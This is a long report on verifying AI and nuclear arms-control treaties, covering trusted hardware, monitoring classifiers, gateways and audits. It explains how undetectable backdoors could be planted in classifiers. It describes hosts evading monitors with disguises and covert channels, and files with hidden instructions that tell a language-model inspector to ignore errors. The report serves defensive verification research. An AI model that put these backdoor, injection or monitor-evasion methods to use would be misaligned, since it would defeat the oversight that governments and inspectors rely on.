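Kryukov and colleagues call anything that could selectively change the result a "hidden switch". It needs a mechanism that alters the result and a channel for triggering it. They argue that complete documentation will expose any such switch in software, because reviewers can examine every instruction. Documentation cannot expose one in a chip, because it does not show what the factory actually built.

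Engineers call malicious circuitry in a chip a hardware trojan. One of the stealthiest kinds adds no circuitry and instead changes the dopants, the traces of other elements that chipmakers mix into silicon to control how each transistor conducts. An attacker who changes the dopants in a few transistors can make a circuit misbehave without altering its layout, and Cankaya describes the result as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The evidence for this attack comes from the laboratory. Schneier on Security's *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* (2018) reproduces the abstract of the paper that proposed it, according to which nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a successful trojan would go unreported.

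The inspector can also try to block the trigger. Kryukov and colleagues would put the processor in a shielded housing and filter its cables, so that no radio signal or disturbance on the power line could reach the switch. An AI sensor is harder to isolate, because the host controls the signal the sensor measures. The host could run a program that makes the chips' power draw rise and fall in a coded pattern, and a shield that blocked the pattern would also block the measurement.

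Where to get the chips is another dilemma. Kryukov and colleagues suggest buying ordinary ones on the open market from several makers. That makes it hard to target the treaty device, but Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, report that most methods for detecting trojans do not work on off-the-shelf processors, because the buyer cannot see inside them and has no trusted reference chip. A custom chip comes with a reference design, but its makers may know what it is for. According to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, trojans are the greater risk during design and manufacturing. A domestic factory is not a complete answer either, even for the government that controls it. Experts in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* warn that spies could work there too, and that chip designers license blocks of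 circuitry from other firms without knowing much about how secure those blocks are.

Better inspection might ease the dilemma. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, shines infrared light through the back of a chip and photographs the circuitry with a lightly modified digital camera. The images show the chip's larger structures and can rule out extra circuitry that might falsify the results of a self-test, which then checks the finer details. Because the method leaves the chip intact, both sides could examine the installed chip itself instead of judging it by copies. The images would probably not reveal a change in dopants, so the self-test would have to catch that.

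Huang has since designed a chip for this kind of inspection, the Baochip-1x. Open Source For You's *Verifiable Silicon Debuts at Scale* reported that it would first appear in the electronic badges for DEF CON 34, a hacker conference. A conference badge is a much less demanding use than treaty monitoring, but it gives many skeptical people a modern chip they can inspect.

### Hardware from the host, firmware from the inspector

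Another remedy is to have the host and the inspector each supply part of the device. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, adapt the TRIS warhead detector, in which a "red side" handles secrets and a "black side" displays the answer. In their version, the host supplies the red side's hardware, and the inspector supplies its firmware, the code that runs directly on that hardware. Each party also gets its own black side.

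The host knows that its own hardware contains no foreign transmitter. The inspector knows what the code should do and receives the verdict on equipment it provided. However, the host's hardware might not run the code faithfully. The inspector's code might also hide the host's secrets in the verdict or its timing, so the host has to review the code before allowing it to run.

The order of delivery could matter a lot. If the host hands over the hardware first, and the inspector locks it away before revealing the code, the host has to build any trojan without knowing which instructions it must subvert. The inspector loses this advantage if the host can modify the hardware after reading the code, so the scheme still depends on custody. The advantage also weakens over time, because a host that has seen the first version of the code can prepare its next batch of hardware with that code in mind.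 Brotz and colleagues present a design concept, so it remains unclear how well this division between the host's hardware and the inspector's code would work against a determined opponent.

### A warhead detector built around an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser tried to avoid modern chips. Their prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, whereas current processors have billions. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, reconstructed its circuit diagram and built a working copy out of individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that perhaps no other microprocessor is better understood.

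They give two reasons to trust a 1970s processor. A chip this limited has little capacity to run hidden software, and nobody at the time is likely to have planted a flaw that has stayed secret and also defeats an inspection system that did not exist yet.

The prototype performs a template check like the one in TRIS. Two custom expansion cards power a gamma-ray detector and turn each detected ray into a number from 0 to 255, depending on its energy. The computer counts 262,144 rays, which takes two to three minutes at a typical rate of 2,000 per second, and sorts them into 12 broad energy bins. It then compares them with the template:

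χ² = sum over the 12 bins of (measured count − template count)² ÷ template count

A small total means the two items match. To test this, Kütt and Glaser used cobalt-60 as the genuine item and added a weak cesium-137 source to make a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results did not overlap. They set an arbitrary cutoff of 100, but real treaty partners would have to negotiate one. All the software fits in about 4,000 bytes.

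The prototype shows that a very simple processor can do useful inspection work, but not that the whole device is trustworthy. The expansion cards contain newer components, including a commercial high-voltage module and the chip that digitizes the signal, which a host could attack. The 6502 is also still in production, so a host could put a new, altered chip in an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser propose checking chips with high-resolution X-rays or confirming their age directly. In an AI sensor, forty-year-old electronics might not survive years of continuous use, and every replacement would need its own inspection.

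### Reviewing, building and proving the code

Even with perfect hardware, both sides need to know what the code does. They can start by reading the source code, the version that programmers write. But the device runs machine code, which a compiler translates from the source, so the device could still do something that the source code doesn't show.

Reproducible builds close part of this gap. Programmers remove everything that makes the compiler's output vary, such as dates and file locations, so that the same source always produces the same machine code. Each government can then compile the source on its own computers and check that the result matches the device's memory bit for bit. This would expose a host that altered the code after the review.

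It would not expose a compromised compiler that both governments used. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the problem in 1984. A compiler can insert a backdoor whenever it compiles a particular program, and can insert the code that does this whenever it compiles a new version of itself, so the backdoor doesn't appear in any source code. The standard defense is to build the suspect compiler from its source with a second, independent compiler, then use the result to build the same source again. If the final copy differs from the suspect compiler, something is wrong. The test works unless someone has compromised both compilers in the same way.

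A very small program can avoid the problem. Kütt and Glaser wrote theirs in assembly language, in which each line corresponds to one processor instruction. If an instruction averages two bytes, a 4,000-byte program has about 2,000 lines, or 40 printed pages. Experts from both governments could read all of it and compare it with the device's memory by hand.

For larger programs, engineers can go beyond careful reading and use formal verification. They write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the code obeys it for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system and one of the open-source projects that Aarne and Petrie consider promising. In 2009 its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of code matched their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Cankaya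 thinks that in a treaty device, only very minimal logic, such as comparing bits or checking a signature on a piece of code, can reach this standard.

A proof covers the code but not the chip that runs it, so a hardware trojan can still change the answer. It usually also leaves out side channels, such as radio emissions or small variations in power draw that depend on the secret data. Kryukov and colleagues dealt with one such channel, timing, by requiring the device to issue every result after the same delay.

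The specification can also be wrong. Suppose it states that the device must report "compliant" whenever the total of its readings is below the limit. A host could unplug the probe, and the readings would fall to zero. The device would then report "compliant", as the proof guarantees. To prevent this, the specification would need a rule for missing readings. Some verdicts are also hard to specify. Engineers can define "the sum exceeds the limit" precisely, but they have no comparable definition of what training looks like in a power signal.

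AI may make it cheaper to prove that the code meets its specification. Proofs suit AI well because a small program can check them no matter who or what wrote them. Each government could run its own checker, so neither would have to trust the AI, but people would still have to agree on the specification.

AI that searches for bugs helps both attackers and defenders. A host that found a way to force a "compliant" verdict would want to keep it secret, as would an inspector that found a flaw that leaks the host's data. But each side has a strong reason to look for the flaws the other would hide. If both have capable tools and plenty of time before installation, their searches should make a small, frozen program safer. A large program with frequent updates would keep giving each side chances to find new flaws before the other does.

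### Whether two rivals can trust a modern chip

The most ambitious plan for a jointly trusted processor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between each AI chip and everything else, where it can read all the data going in and out. The processor and the AI chip share a sealed enclosure. If anyone tampers with it, a separate circuit erases the secret keys the device uses to sign its reports, and could also destroy the AI chip.

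*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the guarantee processor can be smaller, simpler and slower than the chip it watches, and that its makers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Anyone could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Scher and Thiergart agree that a separate processor needs far less performance, but they see only limited precedent for a high-performance chip that rival states both trust.

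The flexHEG reports acknowledge that early versions might have to compromise on security. Aarne and Petrie do not expect the enclosure to be perfectly tamper-proof at first, and they note that physical defenses are much harder to verify formally than code or chip logic. Regular updates are another difficulty. The first report suggests that the AI chip could stop working unless its guarantee processor installs new firmware every three months or so. Updates would fix newly discovered flaws, but both governments would have to review and approve the code each time.

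*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check, from design through manufacturing, that a chip is what it is supposed to be, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites this finding as a reason to avoid shared chips. It lists attacks that no software update can fix, including malicious licensed circuitry, altered dopants and a different piece of silicon swapped into the package.

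Ilhan and colleagues are more hopeful. They recommend combining several techniques, with the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do the most damage, and they believe shared methods could support cooperation even between geopolitical rivals. It is still unclear whether the combination would be enough. Combining techniques helps most when they fail independently, and a well-hidden dopant change might get past several kinds of imaging at once.

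Cankaya advises the field to "strongly" lower the priority of general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states could both trust. This is partly because Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months, and securing a chip's supply chain takes years even when only one government has to trust the chip. In Cankaya's alternative, each side relies only on its own processors and compares results, and both sides need to inspect only simple optical and other analog components.

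The advice is persuasive for a treaty that governments might need soon, and for any chip powerful enough to rerun AI workloads. It is less persuasive as a case against a small processor with one fixed task. Cankaya says that nuclear researchers failed at anything more complex than extremely minimal chips, so the minimal ones may still be workable. But Cankaya's own rules are stricter and treat any chip from outside the relying party's country as untrusted, even after inspection.

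### Which verdicts a simple processor could handle

The 6502 makes a useful benchmark. It runs at about one million cycles per second and can directly address 65,536 bytes of memory.

| Verdict | What the processor has to do | Could a 6502 do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Energy total for a building, or a flag when it passes a limit | Add two readings a second and compare the sum with a fixed number | Yes |
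| Training flag from a building's power rhythm | Search 600 readings for a repeating cycle every five minutes | Probably |
| Chip count from digital signatures | Check one signature per chip | Too slowly for a large site |
| Training flag from chip telemetry | Run 400 decision trees on 166 statistics | Only with much smaller trees |
| Training flag from a fast power probe | Analyze ten million readings a second | No |

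Adding up energy is trivial, and a six-byte counter could hold a year of readings. Searching for a rhythm is harder, but the processor has 500,000 cycles between readings. If one multiplication takes 500 cycles, the processor can do 1,000 of them in that time, which should be enough to test many possible frequencies.

Signatures require arithmetic on very large numbers, and checking 100,000 of them at one minute each would take 69 days. Memory challenges would avoid the signatures, but the most demanding kind must detect a delay of about a microsecond, which would reveal a fetch from another server. The processor's clock is too coarse for this because one cycle also lasts a microsecond, so a separate timing circuit would have to measure the delay.

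Memory limits the telemetry classifier. Even if the trees filled all of it, each would get about 163 bytes, enough for perhaps 40 yes-or-no tests. The processor could not keep up with the fast probe, which would deliver ten readings per processor cycle. Reducing the data 256-fold would still leave about 39,000 readings a second, nearly twice the rate at which the Apple IIe prototype could record events.

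A somewhat newer chip could do more. In 2007, Kryukov and colleagues wanted at least 100 million arithmetic operations a second and preferred a signal processor, a chip specialized for analyzing measurements. Such a chip could probably run the telemetry classifier, but it would be much harder to inspect than a 6502.

A processor that both sides trust therefore looks most realistic for totaling energy use and checking fixed limits. But those verdicts are among the easier ones to evade, since Kimpson and colleagues found that a host could hide a lot of computation from a power meter. The classifiers that recognize training more reliably need a more capable chip and depend on thousands of fitted numbers that neither government can check by reading them.

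## Getting both sides to trust a machine-learning classifier

Two governments can review ordinary code because a programmer can explain the purpose of every instruction. A classifier also runs on a short program, but that program only combines a long list of numbers. A fitting procedure adjusted those numbers until the classifier gave the right answers on a set of examples, and nobody can explain why a particular number is 0.31 and not 0.29. A reviewer can find out how the classifier treats an unfamiliar workload only by testing it on that workload, and there are too many possible sensor readings to test them all.

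Trust in a classifier also depends on the examples used to train it. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier missed one disguise completely until they added examples of it. Whoever supplies the examples for a treaty classifier could deliberately create a similar blind spot by leaving out a disguise or labeling some AI training runs as inference. The classifier could still score well on ordinary tests.

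### Classifiers for warheads

Sandia's linear classifier, which adds a few weights to its running scores for each gamma ray, is about as readable as a fitted classifier can be. It has one weight for each of 8,127 energy levels in each of four categories, or about 32,500 weights. Padilla and colleagues plotted the weights against energy, so a physicist could question a large weight at an energy where no relevant isotope emits gamma rays.

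The classifier lost little accuracy by being this simple. Its 83% matched the best of nine standard classifiers fitted to the same data, none of which could process rays one at a time. The score fell to 73% when the classifier had to choose among all four categories, with each category weighted equally. The most common error was to label other material as weapons-grade uranium. Many of the other samples contained uranium just below the 90% enrichment threshold, and such uranium gives off almost the same radiation as uranium just above it.

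*Algorithmically Secure Classification of Weapons-Grade Nuclear Material for Treaty Verification* (Komkov, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural version based on the same principle. Each gamma ray adds to as many as 1,024 running totals, called the buffer, and a small neural network turns the totals into a verdict at the end of the measurement. The best version was 86% accurate, compared with 89% for a network that received the whole spectrum. The improvement over the linear classifier's 83% may be due to a larger set of examples rather than the neural network. All these figures come from simulated spectra without random noise. Sandia's final report on the project, *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification* (Padilla, Siefert and colleagues), gives an accuracy of over 90% with common gamma-ray detectors.

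The host also needs to know whether someone who obtained the buffer could work backward to the spectrum. Komkov and colleagues tested this with a standard formula:

reconstructed spectrum = pseudo-inverse of the weights × (totals − starting values)

Many different spectra would produce the same totals, and the pseudo-inverse gives the one with the smallest values overall. Human analysts looked at many of these reconstructions and could not identify any of them. Komkov and colleagues left a rigorous proof to a later paper.

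The test is weak evidence of secrecy. The fitting procedure rewarded weights that made this reconstruction fail, so we can infer little about other methods from its failure. The formula also doesn't use what an attacker would know about spectra, such as the energies at which peaks can appear. An attacker could instead simulate warheads, varying perhaps twenty properties such as the thickness of each layer, and look for one that produces the recorded totals. That search might well succeed with twenty unknowns and 1,024 totals, the number in the most accurate version. Komkov and colleagues describe the unreadable reconstructions as coming from buffers of up to 512.

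The linear classifier's scores reveal much less because there are only four of them. If an AI sensor discards its raw recording but keeps 166 statistics for every 30 seconds, those statistics might still reveal something about the model's design.

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes a deep neural network that would need no reference warhead. A neutron source causes fission in the object's uranium-235. The emerging neutrons pass through a polyethylene plate with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has filled in a secret random pattern, and reach 1,024 detectors that contain no electronics. The plate scrambles the image of the object's shape, but the neutron counts still depend on how much uranium-235 is present. The network uses these counts to determine whether the object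 contains enough highly enriched uranium for a chain reaction.

Lyu and colleagues trained the network on simulations. One genuine warhead was a simplified public design containing 12 kg of uranium enriched to 96%. Fakes had uranium enriched to only 49% or were missing 4 kg of it. The network was also supposed to classify loose uranium of the right mass and enrichment as genuine, to show that it did not rely on the weapon's design. Leaving out the design protects the host's secrets, but it would also let a host present a box of uranium parts as a warhead and keep the real one elsewhere.

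The two governments would build the network together. The host would declare its nuclear material, and the inspector would model it under the host's supervision. Both would then run the simulations, train the network and seal the finished program until the inspection. The host would have to limit the declared data to properties such as mass and enrichment, or the inspector would learn the design that the network is meant to hide.

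It is hard to judge how well the scheme works. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* reported "extremely high accuracy", but Lyu and colleagues give no figure, and they withheld some of their test designs because they were secret. Training starts from random numbers and restarts from different ones if the error rate is too high. Who chooses these numbers matters a great deal, but the procedure does not specify it.

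### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. The trainer keeps a secret key that lets them reverse the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. An efficient test is one that doesn't take an astronomically long time, as trying every possible key would. If a host had trained the sensor's classifier, the host might be able to add a faint pattern to its chips' power draw so that the sensor reports training as inference.

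One version of the proof uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a step that treats part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and reverses the answer if the signature is valid. Only the keyholder can produce valid signatures, so a tester has practically no chance of finding one. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the extra step from someone who reads the weights, so this version is less of a concern in a treaty that gives both sides the complete classifier.

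The other version hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and training data. It applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The trainer draws those numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains the key. The trainer can otherwise run the agreed program on the agreed data and hand over everything except the key.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to some deeper networks. The backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a very different one that the network treats almost identically. The paper also reports a flaw in one of the 2022 constructions that let an outsider without the key efficiently find inputs that worked better than the trainer's.

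| Construction | Classifiers it covers | What the tester can see | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures (2022) | Any | Answers to chosen inputs | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Random features (2022) | Networks with one hidden layer and fixed random first-layer weights | All weights and training data | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
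| Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) | Deeper networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the others | All weights | Certain lattice problems are hard, so that outsiders cannot find such inputs |

The proofs for testers who can see the weights do not cover the random forests in the AI experiments, or ordinary networks in which training changes every layer. They also assume that the attacker can choose the input exactly, whereas a host would have to make real chips produce the right pattern despite noise. So it is unclear whether anyone could plant such a backdoor in a treaty sensor. But the results are a good reason not to accept a classifier that one side trained alone, however well it performs in tests.

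### Training the classifier together

Since the most troubling backdoors depend on rigged random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that several parties generate the numbers jointly. Two governments could each choose a secret number and publish a cryptographic hash of it, which commits them to the number without revealing it. Both would then reveal their numbers, and the training program would combine them into a seed that neither side could have predicted.

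Each government could then train the classifier on its own computers and compare every number in the result. Repeating the training would take a great deal of computation for a large language model, but it would be easy here because Rahman and Tajdari's collection had only 1,404 runs. The program would have to perform its arithmetic in a fixed order, because a different order could change the rounding and produce small differences.

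The remaining risk is the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, offers some reassurance about backdoors that enter only through the labels on the examples. If a training program can learn the secret trigger from labeled examples, a defender can learn it too by running the same program on as many examples. Kaneko's experiments on four language models supported this. The result does not cover rigged random numbers or direct changes to the weights, but joint training would deal with both. A bigger limitation is that the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger, which a cheating host would withhold.

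Both sides should make their own recordings, mainly of public models on the agreed chips, so that each can repeat the other's measurements. Each could also hold back a private test set. Joint training prevents either side from rigging the fitting procedure. But these measures can't ensure that the training examples are complete, because a host that has found a good disguise can keep it secret.

Another approach tries to remove backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two results. The random number hides which sum the user wants, so repeating this many times and taking the most common answer nearly always gives the right result.

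The method works for classifiers if the true answers follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear function or a shallow decision tree. No one knows whether the difference between training and inference in a power signal fits such a pattern. The method is also less useful when both governments can easily retrain the classifier from scratch.

A third option is to keep the classifier small enough to analyze completely. A decision tree with 40 yes-or-no tests sorts every possible reading into 41 groups, which experts could review individually. A forest of 400 such trees has 16,400 groups, and its verdict depends on how the trees' votes combine. Software can search those combinations for unwanted behavior, although the search becomes impractical for large forests. It could check, for example, whether a change smaller than the sensor's measurement error can reverse a confident verdict. Passing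 that check would rule out backdoors that rely on very slight changes, but not those that rely on a larger disguise.

### When the host knows the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari describe white-box evasion as a disaster scenario equivalent to stealing the classifier from the agency that uses it. Under a treaty between rivals, the host would have legitimate access to the classifier, because it has to inspect it before certifying the device. Joint training would also give the host the training examples and the seed. The host could then run a copy on its own chips and try disguises in private until one worked.

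White-box evasion is therefore the normal case for a treaty sensor. Negotiators should give more weight to a classifier's detection rate for white-box disguises (only 43% for LoRA, even after refitting) than to its overall accuracy.

The inspector could keep the classifier secret and limit the device's output to one bit a month, so that even a malicious classifier could leak very little. But then the host could not tell whether a "violation" verdict was honest. It could dismiss any alarm as a fabrication, and other governments might believe the host.

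A more promising reply is to publish the classifier but keep secret when and where the sensor applies it. Suppose a disguise slows training by 69%, the highest figure in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, and the sensor takes measurements for one hour a day. If the host knows the hour, it can use the disguise only then and lose about 3% of its daily output. If the hour is random and secret, the host has to use the disguise all day and lose the full 69%. The inspector could give the host a commitment to the schedule in advance and reveal the schedule afterwards, so the host could check that nobody had changed it.

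Secret timing does not help against a disguise that is practical enough to use all the time. The device could also choose at random among several classifiers, but if they all rely on the same dip in power, a single disguise might defeat them all.

The sensor should therefore rely on signals that are expensive to fake. The cost of the cheapest successful disguise is probably a better measure of a treaty classifier than its accuracy. The deliberate disguises that researchers have tried against power measurements have so far been costly, but software that smooths a data center's power draw for legitimate reasons costs very little. A host that has the finished classifier might also find cheaper disguises than the researchers did. The expense would also discourage a company more than a government willing to double its budget or wait an extra year for a forbidden model.

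### Language models as inspectors

Some rules cover things that a power meter cannot measure, such as whether a company's training code does what the company declared. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system that both sides trust could check such complex properties without revealing anything else, but they say this depends on favorable developments in AI.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A language model reads the host's private files and answers the inspector's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A simple filter blocks any other answer. The model is meant to run inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. Each answer reveals at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80. The treaty would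 have to limit the number of sessions, since four could leak a 256-bit key.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. When the inspector had the wrong paper, the system always correctly answered that the code did not match it. It was less consistent on three questions about the code alone, such as whether it was production quality. The choice of paper should not have affected those answers, but 18 of the 63 changed between the two rounds. Rowstron attributes this to borderline cases. Verdicts that changed so often would be unacceptable in a treaty, so its questions would have to be much more precise. The test computer also only imitated a secure enclave, and the prototype sent file contents to an outside company's model.

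Manipulated files are a more serious weakness. A host could hide instructions in its code that tell the language model to ignore errors. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text out without making the audit worse, and relies on deterrence instead. The host has to commit to the contents of every file before the audit, then sign a record of everything the model reads. The host therefore cannot adapt its files to the questions, and any planted instructions remain in the record.

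That may be enough between companies that can sue each other. In a treaty, the host would hold the evidence against itself, because Rowstron's system encrypts the full record so that only the host can open it. The treaty could require the host to open it after a dispute, but a host that had cheated might refuse. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an open-source language model in an enclave. Both sides could examine such a model, but white-box evasion is possible here too, because the host could test planted instructions on its own copy until they worked.

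Cankaya proposes running the evaluation on isolated computers, using a random sample of records that the host had committed to earlier. In theory, sampling has to catch only one violation. But a reader commenting on the online forum version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* doubted that this would work if AI agents had to recognize forbidden uses instead of checking a fixed FLOP limit or a list of approved models.

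The parties don't need a language model to answer a question they can express as ordinary code. In a demonstration described in Lawfare, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several organizations could inspect the same code and then run it on their private data.

### Updating the classifier

A classifier reflects the workloads that existed when its makers recorded the examples. New ways of running AI models may cause more trouble than new chips. The telemetry classifier did well on chip models missing from its examples, but one version of the power-probe classifier misclassified all prefill as training. The parties would also need to add examples of new disguises as they discovered them.

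Each update would require both governments to trust a new set of numbers. A treaty between two states would probably have no neutral body to decide for them. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, found that the parties inspect each other under 95% of bilateral treaties. Either side might also benefit from delay. A host that had found a way to fool the old classifier would want to keep it, and an inspector could hold up a rival's new chips by refusing to approve a version that covered them.

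The treaty could reduce both temptations by settling in advance what happens during a disagreement. Before using a new type of chip or workload, the host would let both sides record examples of it. Until both sides approved a classifier that covered it, the inspector would count all computation on machines using it as training. This would give the host a reason to cooperate, and a deadline for objections would stop the inspector from delaying indefinitely.

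For each update, the two governments should retrain the classifier on both old and new examples, because it might otherwise stop recognizing older disguises. They should also generate a new seed together and repeat their private tests. The old and new versions could then run side by side for a month, with only the old one issuing official verdicts. Because the device does not keep its raw recordings, this would be the safest way to compare the two versions on the host's real work. The number of disagreements between them could reveal something about that work, so the device should report only whether it stayed below an agreed limit.

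Updating the classifier only once a year would give each side few opportunities to insert hidden changes. But a host that found a way to disguise banned work just after an update could use it for almost a year, and the 100,000 chips in the earlier example need only 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty would therefore need a procedure for emergency updates that took days, or a cruder limit, such as a cap on the site's total energy use, that applied until the new classifier was ready.

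## Replacing the jointly trusted device with duplicate computation

Two governments that cannot agree on a processor could each supply their own. Both processors would receive the same data and run the same calculation, and a result would leave the building only if the answers matched. A false "compliant" verdict could therefore leave only if the inspector's own processor also produced it, and stolen data only if the host's own processor produced the same message. Neither government would have to prove that the other's chips contain no hidden switches.

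Two papers from 2026 work out this idea for AI data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in June, specifies a Secure Gateway Device that records everything going in and out. The working paper by Cankaya, who also led the work on the gateway, adds the equipment that examines those records later. The gateway can be very simple because it does not have to analyze what it records.

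### Recording traffic that the inspector never reads

A chatbot's reply comes from a model running on a group of perhaps a few hundred chips. Guards make sure that only monitored cables connect the group to the outside world. The gateway sits on one of these cables, between the chips and the equipment that encrypts outgoing traffic, so it receives the reply as plain text.

The gateway first removes places where the host could hide a message. Every network packet has a header with delivery information, and the sender can freely choose some of the header's values. For example, a sender can signal one bit per connection by choosing between two port numbers, which at 1,000 connections a second adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites these values with random numbers that both sides generate jointly, so neither side can use them to send a message. It also holds packets for a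 few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule and in a fixed order, because their timing and order could also carry information.

A processor that the inspector relies on then hashes the reply and sends the inspector only the hash. The host keeps the full text and a log matching each hash to its request. The hash commits the host to that text without revealing it.

If each hash covered a single token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and match the results to the gateway's hashes to read the reply. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this. The number of hashes would still reveal how much traffic the site handled, unless the gateway produced one hash per fixed period.

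### Splitters, re-emission and one-way links

The inspector's hash processor receives the host's traffic unencrypted, so the host has to be certain that the processor sends out only hashes. A passive fiber splitter on the outgoing cable provides most of that certainty by giving the host an exact copy of what the inspector receives. The host recalculates the hashes from its own records and compares them with the copy. The simplest kind of splitter consists of glass fibers fused together, so that light entering one fiber leaves through several. It contains no electronics, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope.

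A dishonest processor could still send the correct hashes while hiding a message in their timing or in small changes to the light. To prevent this, the host's equipment converts the signal from light to electricity and back, then sends it out at times the host controls, so that only the hashes get through.

This re-emission protects the host, but the host's equipment could alter the hashes as they pass through. A second splitter therefore returns a copy of the re-emitted signal to the inspector's processor, which checks it against the original.

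The inspector also has to send requests into the building without letting secrets out. A one-way optical link does this by using a laser at the inspector's end, which can only send light, and a detector at the other end, which can only receive it. The host can add splitters to check for light traveling back toward the inspector.

### Auditing a random sample

The host's data never leaves the site. The audit takes place in a sealed room there, with at least three separate computers: one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one from a third party. Cankaya describes the following sequence:

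1. The inspector chooses hashes at random and sends the list in over the one-way link.
2. The host supplies the matching records and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each computer hashes the records and checks that the result matches the hash from the gateway.
4. Each computer reruns the model and compares the output with the recorded reply.
5. Each computer checks the work against the treaty's rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list. Language-model inspectors could handle less precise rules.
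6. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both governments, normally just the list of hashes that passed.

A missing record, or one that does not match its hash, counts as a failure by the host. If the rerun gives a different output or the computers' results do not match each other, the two governments have to investigate.

Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are the chips that rivals find hardest to trust. Each side's small trusted processor therefore gives such a chip the inputs but not the recorded output, which a sabotaged chip would need in order to fake a match.

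As with dismantling devices, the inspector needs only a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of detecting a host that falsifies 0.1% of its records. With 100 checks, the chance is less than 10%. These chances barely depend on the total number of records, so a huge site needs about as many checks as a small one.

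Enforcing a treaty ceiling might take even fewer checks. At the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example, a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 8% of a year's computation. If the host hid the run behind false records that each covered the same amount of computation, 40 random checks over the year would have about a 96% chance of hitting at least one of them.

The checks have to be independent. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) considers an audit that reruns 50 batches, each containing 64 requests processed together. Cankaya counts this as 3,200 checks, with a 96% chance of detecting false records if they make up 0.1% of the total. That is correct if the false records are scattered. If the host falsified whole batches, the audit would amount to 50 checks, and the chance of detection would fall to 5%. Drawing the 3,200 requests separately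 would avoid this problem.

Sampling also cannot find work that left no record. A hidden training run might send nothing through the gateway until it finished, and the gateway is designed mainly to stop the results from leaving. To rule out the run itself, the inspector would have to show that the declared work kept the chips too busy for anything else. That is difficult because even well-run training jobs leave at least half of a chip's peak speed unused. Cankaya proposes comparing the declared work with a simulation of the hardware's memory and processing capacity, but the research on this method is unpublished. Until the method is ready, the system would need a power meter or memory test to check for unrecorded work.

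### Why the rerun has to match exactly

If inspectors accept a rerun that nearly matches, a dishonest host can hide information in the difference. Chatbots choose each token partly at random, but the host can record the random numbers to make the choices repeatable. Even then, small rounding differences occasionally change which token the model chooses. The host could pick among the acceptable tokens to encode a secret message.

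The gateway's designers estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still leak this way. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate assumes that the site runs at full capacity and that the host controls every reply. On those assumptions, this is by far the largest remaining leak through the gateway. Inexact reruns would also cause constant disagreements in the sealed room, where each side uses different hardware.

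The rounding differences come from the order of addition. Suppose a calculator keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums into pieces, and the order in which they combine the pieces depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch.

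Researchers have made rapid progress on this problem. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote software that gives the same output for any batch size but reduces the chips' throughput by about 20%. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported achieving the same for a frontier model with minimal overhead.

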